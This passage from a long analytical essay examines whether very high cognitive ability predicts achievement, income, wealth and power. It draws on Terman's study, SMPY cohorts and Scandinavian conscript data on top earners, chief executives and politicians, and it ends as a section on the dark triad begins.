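The highest scorers did better on most of these measures even though they were about two and a half years younger on average. But they were no less likely to have poor grades, and Terman and Oden thought many of them had achieved less than expected for their ability. The ratings of success are also based on small numbers, apparently 13 and 5 men out of 39. Among the women, the highest scorers were more likely to average an A in college (21 percent, compared with 12 percent of all the women) but slightly less likely to graduate.

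Terman and Oden concluded that no IQ cutoff could separate "potential genius from relative mediocrity". Some of their most accomplished participants had scored below the sample's average. These cases fit a gradual effect of ability, with many exceptions, at least as well as they fit a threshold above which more ability stops mattering.

Feldman (1984), in *A Follow-up of Subjects Scoring above 180 I.Q*, studied people with higher scores and got a more discouraging result. He compared all 26 of Terman's participants who had scored 180 or more with 26 others drawn at random from the study. Hollingworth had regarded children at this level as potential geniuses who could be expected to produce original work of lasting merit. Feldman and Morelock (2003), in *Extreme Precocity*, write that the 1984 study did not support her expectations.

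That is good evidence against expecting genius from every child with an IQ of 180, but weak evidence that the extra ability made no difference. The study's entry in the World Database of Happiness' *Correlational findings* lists 52 people in total and attrition of 25 percent. If the underlying doctorate rate were 27 percent for one group (the rate among Terman's men) and twice that for the other, two samples of 26 would show a statistically significant difference only about half the time. For an outcome as rare as a major scientific prize, they would almost certainly show no significant difference.

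### How a study can produce a false threshold

Lubinski and Benbow say a study needs four things to detect differences within the top 1 percent: a test hard enough to tell these people apart, a large sample, several outcomes that are rare or not capped at a low level, and enough years between the test and the outcomes. Terman's study covered enough years but had problems with the other three requirements.

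Terman and Oden noted that their test had too few hard items at the top. As a result, some participants who should have scored an IQ of 170 or more scored lower. The comparison group then includes people who belong in the high group, which makes the difference between the groups look smaller than it is. On a test with an even lower ceiling, everyone above a certain point gets about the same score. The remaining differences are mostly luck, which does not predict achievements such as patents. A graph of achievement against test scores will therefore flatten near the top even if achievement keeps rising with ability.

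Measures of achievement can also have a ceiling. In *What Happened to the Participants of the Math Olympiad 1971?*, Gasser (2019) scored the later occupations of the eight members of Hungary's winning team for prestige. They averaged 156.5, compared with 142.8 for the Swedish team, but with so few people the difference was not statistically significant. A university professor received 167 points whether or not they had ever proved an important theorem, so the scale can't capture much of what might distinguish one outstanding mathematician from another.

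### Why successful and unsuccessful men had similar IQs

Terman and Oden also worked backward from success to IQ. They and a third judge read the records of 730 men aged 25 or older and picked out the 150 most successful, the A group, and the 150 least successful, the C group. They judged success mainly by how far a man had used his superior intellect. More than two thirds of the A group were in the professions, including 27 college or university teachers, while nearly half of the C group were in clerical work, skilled trades or retail business.

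The A and C groups had similar IQs, averaging 155 and 150 on the childhood Stanford-Binet. According to *Does High IQ Equal Success*, Oden's later follow-up, in 1968, found essentially the same IQ levels in the 100 most successful men and the 100 least successful. Nautilus' *Your IQ Matters Less Than You Think* concludes that intelligence was not a determining factor in which of Terman's men succeeded.

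But the five-point gap in childhood is too large to plausibly be due to chance, and it equals about 0.44 of the standard deviation within the two groups. On a test of verbal reasoning and knowledge that the men took in 1940, the gap was about 0.6 of a standard deviation. Education may have widened the 1940 gap, since 90 percent of the A group had graduated from college compared with 37 percent of the C group, but it can't explain the childhood gap.

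We should expect a gap of roughly this size even if ability matters a good deal, because a correlation weakens when everyone in the sample scores within a narrow band, an effect called restriction of range. Suppose again that ability and achievement correlate at 0.5 in the whole population. Each additional SD of ability then goes with half an SD more achievement, including within the top 1 percent. But ability varies much less within that group, where its SD is only 0.31 of the population's. Everything else that affects achievement, such as health, ambition and luck, still varies as much as in the whole population, so the correlation within the group drops to about 0.18.

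At that correlation, the most successful fifth of the group would outscore the least successful fifth by about half of the group's own standard deviation, close to what Terman and Oden found. On a modern IQ scale, this would come to just over two points. The similar IQs of the A and C groups are therefore not evidence that more ability had stopped helping. (The criterion may also have hidden some of the effect. A man with an IQ of 180 in a middling job had made less use of his intellect than a man with an IQ of 140 in the same job, and the judges could have marked him down for it.)

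The same imaginary population shows why SMPY's quartiles can still differ so much. If 1 person in 10,000 reaches some achievement, about 0.17 percent of the bottom quarter of the top 1 percent would reach it, compared with about 0.7 percent of the top quarter, or four times as many. For an achievement that 1 person in 100 reaches, such as a patent, the rates would be about 9 and 19 percent, or about twice as many. The ratio is larger for rarer achievements because a small shift in a group's average has its largest proportional effect far out in the tail.

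With a correlation of 0.18, ability would still account for only about 3 percent of the variation in achievement within the top 1 percent (0.18 squared), and more than 99 percent of the top quarter by ability would never reach the 1-in-10,000 level of achievement. SMPY's researchers tend to report ratios, while writers who play down IQ tend to compare averages, but both can be describing the same weak correlation.

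### Mathematical and verbal tilt

A single total score also doesn't show the difference between a person's mathematical and verbal ability, which psychologists call ability tilt. Lubinski, Webb and colleagues (2001) divided the profoundly gifted into a high-math group, a high-verbal group and a "high-flat" group whose two abilities were closer to equal, and compared the paths they chose.

The tilt at 12 predicted fairly well the kind of work people did later. In both SMPY's and Duke's samples, those who went on to literary and other verbal work tended to have been stronger verbally, and those who contributed to science and technology tended to have been stronger in mathematics. Lubinski and colleagues found that 14.5 percent of the profoundly gifted held at least one patent, compared with 19 percent of those who had qualified through mathematics, which implies about 8 percent of those who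 had qualified only through their verbal scores. The gap is partly because the verbal group included more women, who held fewer patents. Among men, the rates were about 20 percent for the mathematics group and 13 percent for the verbal group.

Spatial ability, such as skill in picturing how an object looks when it turns, improves predictions of the field in which people achieve. Lubinski and Benbow describe 563 participants in the top 1 percent who took spatial tests as well as the SAT in the late 1970s. By age 48, 160 of them had a patent or a refereed publication. Among these 160, mathematical and verbal scores accounted for 10.5 percent of the variation between fields of achievement, and adding spatial ability raised this to 18 percent. People with patents had tended to be stronger spatially than verbally, and the reverse was true of people who published in the humanities or social sciences.

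A test of the threshold claim can underestimate the value of ability if it counts too few kinds of achievement. For example, a study that selects children by their total score and counts only patents would record a child who becomes a distinguished historian as having achieved nothing. SMPY's quartile analysis partly avoids this problem by counting literary publications as well as scientific ones.

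### The graduate students who kept pace

The graduate students in SMPY's fifth cohort are the most interesting evidence that other traits matter. Lubinski and colleagues compared the 586 students with the 380 profoundly gifted participants when both groups were in their mid-thirties. About 78 percent of the graduate students had doctorates and 27 percent held patents, compared with 52 percent and 14.5 percent of the profoundly gifted. The two groups were about equally likely to have tenured or tenure-track posts at the top fifty universities. At 50, they were still roughly level in creative work and professional standing.

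The graduate students were probably less able on average, but no common test measures the difference. They had not taken the SAT at 12. On the quantitative section of the Graduate Record Examination, the men had averaged 750 and the women 736 out of a possible 800, so many of them must have been near the test's ceiling.

The graduate students' success shows that people can reach the same professional level without having been in the top 1 in 10,000 at age 12. This doesn't rule out a benefit from the extra ability, because the graduate students had a long head start in science, while many of the profoundly gifted went into law, medicine or business. Among the profoundly gifted who got posts at the top fifty universities, 22 percent were already full professors in their mid-thirties, compared with 6.5 percent of the graduate students, who were almost two years older on average.

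The claim that other traits matter more is still defensible. Of the 563 participants with spatial scores, 403, or 72 percent, had neither a patent nor a refereed publication by age 48, although all were in the top 1 percent. *When Lightning Strikes Twice* says that high ability must be combined with commitment and opportunity to lead to notable work. Terman and Oden's results also suggest that commitment matters. Three quarters of the A group who answered the question said they had definitely chosen their occupation, compared with 31 percent of the C group, most of whom had drifted into theirs. But men with successful careers may have been more likely to remember choosing them.

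## Income and wealth

Pay is a poor guide to intellectual achievement, since a tenured mathematician can earn less than an orthodontist. But money buys influence, among other things, and people often assume that the cleverest end up with the most of it. Income is what a person receives in a year, while wealth is what a person owns minus what they owe. A surgeon who spends everything has a high income and little wealth, and a company founder may draw a small salary while owning shares worth billions. Fortunes that large are so rare that a study of a few hundred people can't show how often gifted people make them.

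### What SMPY's participants earn near 50

SMPY asked its first two cohorts about their incomes in 2012–13 and the profoundly gifted in 2017–18. Prices rose by about 7 percent in between, so the last two columns of the table show every group's figures in 2017–18 dollars.

| Group | Median as reported | US median at the time | Median, 2017–18 dollars | Full-time workers only, 2017–18 dollars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
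| Men, top 1 in 100 | $140,000 | $51,000 | $150,000 | $161,000 |
| Men, top 1 in 200 | $138,000 | $51,000 | $148,000 | $152,000 |
| Men, top 1 in 10,000 | $170,000 | $56,000 | $170,000 | $176,000 |
| Women, top 1 in 100 | $80,000 | $40,000 | $86,000 | $108,000 |
| Women, top 1 in 200 | $78,000 | $40,000 | $84,000 | $107,000 |
| Women, top 1 in 10,000 | $101,000 | $44,000 | $101,000 | $148,000 |

The typical man in the top 1 in 100 earned 2.7 times the national median for men, and the typical profoundly gifted man earned 3.0 times. The typical women in these groups earned about 2.0 and 2.3 times the national median for women, respectively. These ratios somewhat overstate the participants' advantage, because the national medians appear to cover full-time workers of all ages, and most people earn more at 50 than at 25.

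The income difference between the top 1 in 100 and the top 1 in 10,000 is small by comparison. After the adjustment for prices, the profoundly gifted men earned 13 percent more than the men of the first cohort. Among full-time workers, the difference was 9 percent. The men in the top 1 in 200 earned slightly less than those in the top 1 in 100. If incomes in these groups are about as spread out as those of other American professionals, the margin of error on the 13 percent is roughly 15 points either way, so the true difference could be zero, or it could be more than 25 percent. The profoundly gifted were a few years younger when they answered, and a smaller share of the men worked full-time (83 percent, compared with 89 percent).

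The difference is larger among women, at 18 percent overall and 37 percent for full-time workers. But only about 49 of the profoundly gifted women worked full-time, and part of the 37 percent difference is probably generational.

Ability also affects which careers people choose, and participants differ in how much they care about money. A profoundly gifted person who becomes a professor of mathematics may have given up a much better-paid job in finance. Two groups can therefore have similar median incomes even if one could have earned much more.

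Medians also don't show how high the top incomes are. *Life paths and accomplishments of mathematically precocious males and females*, the 2014 report on the first two cohorts, gave $400,000 as the "top centile" of income for married men in the second cohort. The statistician Andrew Gelman, who had been one of the children in that cohort, wrote in a blog post that he found this hard to believe, because it meant that no more than two or three of the 249 married men earned above $400,000, in a group full of doctors and executives. Lubinski, Benbow and Kell (2015) corrected "top centile" to "top decile", which means that about 25 of the men had reached that level.

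### Lifetime earnings in Terman's sample

Income at 50 can reflect one unusually good or bad year. Terman's participants reported their earnings for most of their lives, so in *Personality, IQ, and lifetime earnings*, the economist Miriam Gensowski (2018) could add up what they had earned between 18 and 75. An earlier version, Gensowski (2013), reports average lifetime earnings of about $3.4 million in 2010 dollars for a sample of 595 men. Gensowski compared men whose parents, childhood finances and early health had been similar.

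Even among these men, a higher childhood IQ went with higher earnings. The effect of one standard deviation of IQ within Terman's sample, about 11 points on the old ratio scale, was about 5 percent, or $184,100 over a lifetime (Los Angeles Times, 2018). The standard deviation of ability in the top 1 percent is only about 0.31 times that in the whole population, so this effect is equivalent to about 17 percent per population standard deviation.

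That figure is fairly close to estimates for ordinary people. *Monetary Valuation of Children's Cognitive Outcomes in Economic Evaluations* reviews studies that put the gain at 0.9 to 2.4 percent of earnings per IQ point, or roughly 14 to 36 percent per 15 points. Terman's men are near the bottom of this range. Chance errors in the childhood test could explain part of the shortfall, because they hide more of the real differences between people whose scores all fall within a narrow range. SMPY's 13 percent for men is an even smaller gain per point, because the cut-offs for its first and third cohorts are 1.4 SDs (21 IQ points) apart. Together, the two samples suggest that extra ability keeps raising pay within the top 1 percent, perhaps at a slower rate.

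Personality had larger effects within the sample. According to Gensowski's summary for general readers, *3 Personality Traits Affect What You Earn* (2018), a man of average extraversion earned about $600,000, or 15 percent, more over his lifetime than an otherwise similar man in the bottom fifth. Conscientiousness (being hard-working, reliable and organized) had about as large an effect. Very agreeable men earned about $270,000 less than men of average agreeableness. All three effects were strongest between the ages of 40 and 60, and among men with postgraduate degrees.

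Terman's sample can make personality look more important than intelligence because he selected children for IQ, not personality. The sample therefore contained nearly the full range of conscientiousness but only a small part of the range of ability. In Gensowski's 2013 version, the effect of one SD of conscientiousness was about 18 percent, almost the same as the 17 percent for a population SD of IQ. The conscientiousness scores came from the men's self-ratings in 1940, when most were around 30, so some may have described themselves as persistent because they already had good jobs.

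The 422 women in the sample earned an average of about $700,000 from their own work, a fifth of what the men earned, and only about half had a lasting career. Among those with a master's degree or more, a higher IQ made no clear difference to a woman's own earnings, but each additional standard deviation of IQ within the sample was associated with about $500,000 less in family earnings. Highly educated women were much less likely to marry, so many had no husband's salary to add to their own. These results reflect American marriage and employment in the 1940s much more than the value of intelligence.

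### Why income predicts wealth badly

Higher income does not guarantee greater wealth. In 2007, the economist Jay Zagorsky examined both, using a survey that has followed a broad sample of Americans since 1979, when they were young. According to Macmillan's *Smart and rich?*, test scores correlated at 0.30 with later income among the 7,403 people he had data on. In Britain, *Childhood Cognitive Ability Predicts Adult Financial Well-Being* similarly found that intelligence at age 10 correlated at 0.24 with monthly income 43 years later.

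Ohio State University's *You Don't Have To Be Smart To Be Rich, Study Finds* (2007) reports that people of below-average intelligence were about as wealthy as higher scorers in similar circumstances. "Your IQ has really no relationship to your wealth," Zagorsky said. Some extremely intelligent participants had got into financial difficulty.

The analysis does not fully support the quotation. "In similar circumstances" means that Zagorsky compared people who were alike in other ways, including how long they had stayed in school. The Wilson Quarterly (2008) reports that each extra year of education beyond a certain point was associated with more than $2,200 in additional net worth, and a divorce with a loss of more than $28,000. Able people tend to stay in school longer. If that schooling makes them richer, comparing people with equal schooling leaves out part of the effect of ability on wealth.

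Wealth is also hard to study statistically. Inheritance, house prices or a single lucky investment can outweigh decades of saving, and a few very large fortunes make averages unstable, so researchers can easily miss a real effect. Zagorsky's result is reasonable evidence that clever people are not much better at holding on to money than others with the same education. It is very weak evidence about the profoundly gifted, because a representative sample of 7,403 people would include about 74 from the top 1 percent in ability and, on average, fewer than one from the top 1 in 10,000.

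### Ability among the highest earners

Swedish records offer a much larger sample, because for decades nearly every Swedish man took an ability test when the army called him up at 18 or 19. *Cognitive Ability and the Demand for Redistribution* describes four subtests of 40 questions each, covering logic, vocabulary, technical understanding and "metal folding", a spatial task. The army converted the total score into a whole number from 1 to 9, known as a stanine. *The Long-Term Cognitive and Socioeconomic Consequences of Birth Intervals* reports a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 2 for this scale, so each step is half a standard deviation.

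This scale does not separate exceptionally intelligent men from reasonably bright ones. The top score, 9, covers everyone more than 1.75 SDs above average, which is about 4 percent of men and corresponds to an IQ of 126 or more.

*The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners* (Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol, 2023) linked these scores to later pay. According to Fortune (2023), the study covered 59,387 men and averaged their earnings over the ages of 35 to 45. Average scores rose with pay up to about 600,000 kronor (€60,000) a year, then leveled off at about 1 SD above the mean. Men in the top 1 percent of earners scored slightly lower than those just below them. Average ability also leveled off, though less clearly, among men in the most prestigious occupations.

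Keuschnigg and colleagues had expected this because of a theory about luck. *Keuschnigg et al.: The Plateauing of Cognitive Ability Among Top Earners*, a post on the blog Oikofuge, traces the theory to a 2012 model by Jerker Denrell and Chengwei Liu, in which early success makes further success more likely. Moderately able people far outnumber extremely able ones, so if a lucky start can take someone to the very top, most people there will be moderately able and lucky. The highest performers may then be less able on average than those a little below them.

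Ordinary luck would not produce a plateau in ability among the highest earners. If ability and earnings both followed normal curves and correlated at 0.37, men at the 90th percentile of earnings would average about 0.5 SDs above the mean in ability, men in the top 1 percent would average about 1.0, and average ability would keep rising to the very top. A plateau requires luck to matter unusually much among the highest earners, or something else to break the pattern there. One candidate is pay in finance. Using Swedish ability data, Böhm found in *Since You're So Rich, You Must* that wages in finance had surged without any improvement in the talent of the people working there.

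Terviö (2023) replied from Finland within weeks in *On the Shape of the Ability-Earnings Relation*, using conscripts' test scores and their earnings at the same ages, 35 to 45. The Finnish and Swedish graphs were very similar below the top tenth of earners. Within the top tenth, the Finns' average ability kept rising with earnings, and faster than it had lower down. On average, men at the 80th percentile of earnings were at about the 60th percentile in ability, men at the 90th were at about the 68th, and men in the top 1 percent were at about the 80th.

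Terviö also checked whether the nine-point scale affected the result. A much finer measure, built from the subtest scores in the Finnish data, produced nearly the same curve. Statistics Finland had replaced each wage in the top 1 percent with the median of that group, which hides the differences within it and should have made a plateau more likely.

A larger study then added Norway, with data on more than 350,000 men in each country, according to its abstract, quoted in *IQ matters more at the very top* (Cowen, 2024). In both countries, the top 1 percent of earners scored about 1 SD higher than men with median earnings, and ability rose most steeply with earnings near the top. Almost none of the top earners had the lowest scores, though some men with high scores earned very little. Terviö and Bratsberg (2024) have published the replication files, *tervio/steeper-at-the-top*.

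Nobody has explained why Sweden differs. Terviö suggests that the two countries may separate wages from capital income differently, which would matter most for company owners. He also considers it plausible that some future top earners in Sweden made little effort on the test, which Swedes took before military service and Finns took in its first weeks. The Swedish scores therefore include men who never served. But more than 85 percent of Finland's top tenth of earners did serve, so the few men missing from the Finnish data would have needed an outsized effect to flatten the curve. In *IQ & Income*, the blogger persistentruminator points to career stage, because the plateau in the Swedish data is much less obvious twenty years into a career than ten. Career stage can't fully explain the difference, since the main Swedish result and the Finnish one use the same ages.

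The plateau looks more like a Swedish peculiarity than a general rule, since the Finnish and Norwegian data don't show it and cover far more men. When the University of Amsterdam (2023) announced the Swedish result, it acknowledged that the study covered only men, only Sweden and only cognitive skills. The results from all three countries mostly concern the broad range of ability rather than the extreme. A sample of 59,387 men would include only about six from the top 1 in 10,000.

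The Swedish finding also concerns the average ability of men who earn a given amount, which is easy to confuse with the average earnings of men with a given ability. Top earners could average 1 SD above the mean in ability even if every extra point of ability raised a man's chances of joining them, because far more men score near +1 SD than near +3. When Terviö graphed the Finnish data by ability instead, average earnings rose across the whole range of scores, somewhat more steeply at the top.

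### Billionaires and small samples

None of these averages shows whether the most gifted people are unusually likely to make enormous fortunes. SMPY's profoundly gifted cohort is much too small to answer that question.

About 1 American adult in 300,000 is a billionaire. If profoundly gifted people were ten times as likely as others to become one, the expected number of billionaires in a cohort of 330 would be 330 ÷ 30,000, or about 0.01. If they were a hundred times as likely, it would still be only 0.11. They would have to be about 600 times as likely for the cohort to have an even chance of including at least one. The absence of billionaires in a cohort of this size therefore shows nothing about whether great ability helps people get extremely rich.

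The wider talent-search movement reached far more children than SMPY followed. According to the 2016 article in Nature, Mark Zuckerberg and Sergey Brin passed through the center for gifted children at Johns Hopkins that grew out of Stanley's work. But two famous names picked from a very large number of former pupils don't show how common great wealth is among them either.

### Rich gifted people and gifted rich people

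Starting with billionaires avoids the problem of small numbers. In *Investigating America's Elite* (2013), the psychologist Jonathan Wai estimated that about 45 percent of American billionaires were in the top 1 percent in ability. He had no test scores for them, so he counted those who had attended a college or graduate school whose typical student had admission scores at that level. This method misses very able people who studied elsewhere and wrongly includes some who were admitted because their parents were rich or alumni, so the true share could be well above or below 45 percent.

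Taken at face value, Wai's estimate implies that a gifted person is far more likely than average to become a billionaire, but still almost certain not to. If a country of 300 million adults had 1,000 billionaires, 450 of them (45 percent) would be in the top 1 percent in ability. The top 1 percent would contain 3 million people, so only about 1 in 6,700 of them (0.015 percent) would be a billionaire.

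If Wai's figure is roughly right, people in the top 1 percent are about 80 times as likely as everyone else to become billionaires. People who mix up the two probabilities may wrongly conclude that gifted children commonly grow up to be very rich because nearly half of all billionaires are gifted, or that intelligence has nothing to do with getting rich because they know several brilliant people with ordinary salaries.

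The two probabilities are closer for high pay, which is much more common than a billion-dollar fortune. In Terviö's data, 29 percent of the men in the top 1 percent of earners had the highest of the nine test scores. Men who scored in the top 1 percent on the Finnish test were among the country's top 1 percent of wage earners in 11 percent of the years between ages 35 and 45, many times the rate for Finnish workers in general.

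## Seeking power and holding it

To find out whether exceptionally able people tend to become powerful, researchers have to look at the posts these people hold as well as their pay. A surgeon may earn several times as much as the head of a government agency, but the agency head may control a budget of billions.

Power-seeking means wanting and pursuing control over people or resources. Many people seek power without getting it, and others hold it without much wanting it, like a scientist who agrees to run a laboratory because nobody else will. Holding power also differs from using it well, since an ambitious and successful politician can still govern badly.

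Job titles show who holds power, questionnaires about values and personality give some idea of who wants it, and ratings by colleagues show, at best, who seems to use it well. None of these measures can replace another. Suppose profoundly gifted people were only half as likely as others to seek a powerful post, but twice as likely to get it when they tried. They would hold such posts at the ordinary rate, and a count of job titles would wrongly suggest that ability made no difference.

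### High-impact posts at age 50

In the surveys at about age 50, SMPY's researchers counted how many participants held posts that the researchers called high-impact. The table shows the percentage of each group that did.

| Post | Men, top 1 in 100 | Men, top 1 in 200 | Men, top 1 in 10,000 | Women, top 1 in 100 | Women, top 1 in 200 | Women, top 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tenured professor at a research-intensive university | 4.7 | 6.4 | 10.3 | 1.3 | 2.5 | 12.7 |
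| Attorney at a major firm, agency or organization | 2.5 | 3.0 | 3.8 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 1.4 |
| Top executive at a Fortune 500 company | 0.6 | 1.2 | 3.0 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.0 |
| Medical leader | 2.1 | 2.4 | 1.9 | 2.2 | 3.7 | 2.8 |
| Senior government post | 3.0 | 2.1 | 0.8 | 2.0 | 3.1 | 2.8 |
| **All high-impact posts** | **12.9** | **15.1** | **19.8** | **7.4** | **12.4** | **19.7** |
| All except professors | 8.2 | 8.7 | 9.5 | 6.1 | 9.9 | 7.0 |

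The researchers had asked experts which jobs were comparable to tenure at a research-intensive university, so the list measures professional standing more than power. It includes tax lawyers at big firms and federal employees at grade GS-14, the second-highest on the main US civil service pay scale. Many senior engineers and analysts reach that grade without running anything large. The list has no separate category for elected office.

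The totals rise steeply with ability. *Life paths and accomplishments of mathematically precocious males and females* had already concluded from the two older cohorts that early mathematical talent predicts "leadership in critical occupational roles". But professors account for most of the rise. Among men, the total is 6.9 percentage points higher for the top 1 in 10,000 than for the top 1 in 100, and professors account for 5.6 of those points. Among women, they account for 11.4 of 12.3 points. Outside universities, the differences between the two ability groups are so small that they could easily be due to chance. Tenured professors have a great deal of freedom, but usually little control over other people or large resources.

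The professorships are more useful as evidence against the threshold claim. When the profoundly gifted were in their late thirties, it was unclear whether they were more likely than the less selective cohorts to have tenure at a major research university. By 50, about 11 percent of them had it, compared with about 4 percent of the first two cohorts at a similar age, a gap too large to be due to chance.

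The share of men in senior government posts shows the opposite pattern, falling from 3.0 percent (21 of 707) to 0.8 percent (2 of 263). A gap that large would occur by chance about one time in twenty. Among women the rate rises slightly, but the higher rate represents only two people. Geography could also explain some of the fall among men, since the first cohort came mainly from Maryland, near Washington and its federal agencies. Two men are too few to show that brilliant people avoid government.

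The rise in corporate executives, from 4 men to 8 in a much smaller group, is less likely to be chance. It is the best evidence in these data that extreme ability is associated with power over large organizations, but the category may be unreliable. In the same survey, 11 of the 255 women in SMPY's graduate-student cohort (4.3 percent) were counted as top executives of Fortune 500 companies. *Who Shines Most Among the Brightest?* (McCabe, Lubinski and Benbow, 2020) found only two in a search of public records for all 346 women who had originally joined that cohort. The two counts may have used different definitions of a top executive, in which case some of the eight profoundly gifted men may also have less power than the category suggests.

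### Chief executives and politicians

Studies that start with powerful people have much larger samples. *Are CEOs Born Leaders?* (Adams, Keloharju and Knüpfer, 2018) linked the Swedish army's test results for more than a million men to records of who later ran a company. The median chief executive of a large company was in the top 17 percent in cognitive ability, or an IQ of about 114. These men had about the same cognitive ability as doctors but scored about half a standard deviation higher in noncognitive ability, which a psychologist assessed in an interview. Even on a combined measure of both abilities and height, the median chief executive was only in the top 5 percent. Sweden had far more managers with better scores who never ran a large company.

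Politicians are also brighter than average. *Who Becomes a Politician?* (Dal Bó, Finan and colleagues, 2017) used the same test to study Sweden's local politicians and members of parliament. Average scores rose with the level of office, and members of parliament scored more than half a standard deviation above the general population. Politicians also tended to outscore their own brothers, so a clever or well-connected family can't be the whole explanation.

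Even with averages this modest, extreme ability could greatly raise a person's chances of reaching office. For example, 1 person in 10,000 might reach a particular office, and those who do might average 0.7 SDs above the mean in ability. If ability and the tendency to reach office both follow the normal curve, the correlation between them is only about 0.18. Yet people in the top 1 in 10,000 for ability would be about ten times as likely as others to reach the office, though roughly 999 out of 1,000 of them never would. This calculation assumes that the relation stays linear at the extreme, which nobody has been able to check.

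The longitudinal studies are too small to add much here, as with Nobel laureates and billionaires. Under the same assumptions, the expected number of people reaching the office would be about 0.4 in SMPY's profoundly gifted cohort and less than one even in Terman's full sample.

American estimates are higher than the Swedish ones. Wai and Rindermann (2015), in *The Path and Performance of a Company Leader*, put about 40 percent of the heads of Fortune 500 companies in the top 1 percent in ability. Wai's earlier study of the American elite gave a similar figure for senators and about half that for members of the House of Representatives. But these estimates, like the one for billionaires, are based on the colleges people attended. If Swedish chief executives' scores are spread out in roughly the usual way, only about 5 percent of them would be in the top 1 percent. Fortune 500 companies are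 larger than most Swedish ones and may select their leaders more strictly, but some of the gap probably comes from judging ability by college.

So ability seems to help people win power, at least up to a level well above average. Within the very top of the range, SMPY's data show that professorships clearly become more common as ability rises and corporate posts may too, but there is no reliable trend in government.

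### What the Study of Values measures

Some of these differences could come from what people want rather than from what they can get. Since the 1970s SMPY has measured its participants' values with the Study of Values, a questionnaire by the psychologists Gordon Allport, Philip Vernon and Gardner Lindzey. Its six scales are theoretical, economic, political, aesthetic, social and religious. McCabe and colleagues explain that the political scale measures how much a person values personal influence and wants power and fame, and that it has little to do with parties or elections.

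The questionnaire makes people choose between values, so the six scores always add up to 240, an average of 40 per scale. If a young physicist scores 52 on the theoretical scale, the other five scores have to average 37.6. A political score of 37 would then mean that the physicist cares less about power than about truth, but not that the physicist wants power less than an ordinary person does, since someone who feels strongly about everything can get the same scores as someone who feels weakly about everything. Psychologists call such scores ipsative.

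SMPY's elite graduate students, both men and women, scored high on theoretical values and low on religious ones. Men scored higher than women on the political scale. Among the profoundly gifted, the men's values were closer to the graduate students' than the women's were. These results are good evidence that many very able people, especially those who go into science, care more about discovering things than about having influence, but the results can't show whether such people want influence more or less than everyone else.

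Values at 13 are also only a rough guide to later values. *A 20-Year Stability Analysis of the Study of Values* (Lubinski, Schmidt and Benbow, 1996) retested 203 participants in the top 1 percent who had first answered the questionnaire at about 13. Across the six scales, the correlation between the two sets of scores averaged about 0.37. Intelligence was much more stable among the Scots tested at 11 and again 59 years later, so childhood test scores predict adult ability considerably better than childhood ambitions predict adult ones.

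### Money, impact and leadership in SMPY's questionnaire

For the age-50 surveys, SMPY's researchers asked nearly 100 social scientists to suggest questions about how people choose to live. The resulting questionnaire has separate lists on work preferences, life values and personal views. Some items concern helping other people, and several others concern ambition.

On average, the men gave higher ratings than the women to earning a high income, making an impact, taking risks and being successful at work. They also cared more about being the best in their field and were more inclined to agree that society should invest in them because their ideas were better than most people's. The pattern of sex differences was similar in all four groups surveyed, from the top 1 in 100 to the profoundly gifted and the elite graduate students. Correlations between groups in the sizes of the gaps across all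 items ranged from 0.69 to 0.83.

This consistency makes it unlikely that the gaps are flukes, but a gap between men and women doesn't show how ambitious either group is. On a five-point scale, average ratings of 2.0 and 1.5 differ by as much as 4.5 and 4.0, even though hardly anyone cares about the item in the first case and nearly everyone does in the second. The researchers also didn't put the same questions to people of ordinary ability, so even a high average wouldn't show that gifted people are unusually ambitious, since an average man might also think that his ideas are better than most people's.

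The items don't quite measure power-seeking either. Someone can make an impact by proving a theorem or designing a better heart valve, without controlling anybody. Believing that society should invest in one's ideas is closer to seeking power, because it makes a claim on other people's resources, but a scientist applying for a grant makes the same claim and may not want to manage a department.

### What set leaders apart from other elite graduate students

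McCabe and colleagues studied ambition more directly, by comparing people who became leaders with people who had started out in similar positions. SMPY had given the 714 graduate students in its fifth cohort a long set of questionnaires when they joined in 1992. About 25 years later, the researchers searched public records for the students' accomplishments and classified 152 of them, or 21 percent, as leaders in science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM). Of the men, 26 percent were classified as leaders, compared with 16 percent of the women.

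The study mostly defined leadership as scientific eminence, so its results are about who rises in science and much less about who comes to run organizations. Participants could qualify as leaders through tenure at a research-intensive university, at least 75 publications, at least 20 patents or at least $2.75 million in federal research grants. Of the 152 leaders, 81 had tenure, 14 held senior government posts and 4 were senior executives at Fortune 500 companies.

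Leaders and nonleaders had similar scores on the Graduate Record Examination. According to the supplement to *Who Shines Most Among the Brightest?*, the male leaders scored slightly higher on all three sections, but none of the differences was statistically significant. Similar scores don't prove that the two groups were equally able, since about 30 percent of the men in each group got the maximum score on the quantitative section.

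Personality distinguished the groups better. The students had ticked which of 300 adjectives described them, and the researchers turned the answers into 37 scales. Both male and female leaders had scored higher than nonleaders on dominance and self-confidence, by small to medium amounts. With 37 scales, about two would be expected to differ by chance for each sex, but the same two are less likely to differ by chance in both. The students answered long before their careers, so career success can't have produced the self-confidence.

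High dominance partly reflects a desire for power. The supplement describes high scorers as people who want to be influential and controlling in their relationships, and who are poised and at ease with others. Low scorers lack confidence and dislike competing. A person could therefore score high through social ease alone. Leaders were also more cooperative and reliable than nonleaders, which suggests they weren't ruthless in seeking power.

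Leaders and nonleaders mostly did not differ significantly on the measures closest to a plain desire for power. There was no significant difference between them on the political scale of the Study of Values. Male leaders and nonleaders also did not differ significantly on an interest scale for people who seek leadership roles, particularly in pursuit of economic goals. At 25, however, the male leaders had placed more importance than the male nonleaders on becoming a leader in their community, success at work and having children.

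Leaders also worked longer hours. In their mid-thirties, male leaders worked an average of 56.5 hours a week and male nonleaders 49.4, a difference of roughly nine ordinary working weeks a year. For women, the averages were 51.9 and 46.0. These figures cover about three quarters of the participants. Leaders also said they would be willing to work more hours in their ideal job than nonleaders did. Success may explain some of this difference, since an assistant professor at a top university has to work hard to keep the job. But as graduate students, the male leaders had already spent about four hours a week less on leisure than the male nonleaders, and the female leaders had spent about seven hours more on research and study than the female nonleaders.

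Among very able young scientists, confidence, assertiveness and long hours predicted later eminence, but valuing power did not. Valuing power could still have a modest effect, because the political scale only measures how much a person values power relative to their other values.

### Intelligence and the dark triad

Another worry is that very clever people may be more manipulative. Psychologists use the term "dark triad" for three traits that often go together: narcissism (an inflated sense of one's own importance and entitlement), Machiavellianism (a cynical willingness to manipulate people) and psychopathy (callousness combined with impulsive, antisocial behavior). All three can involve using other people for one's own ends, so they overlap with power-seeking but aren't the same as it. A conscientious civil servant may want power to fix the railways, and an impulsive psychopath may have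 no long-term plans.

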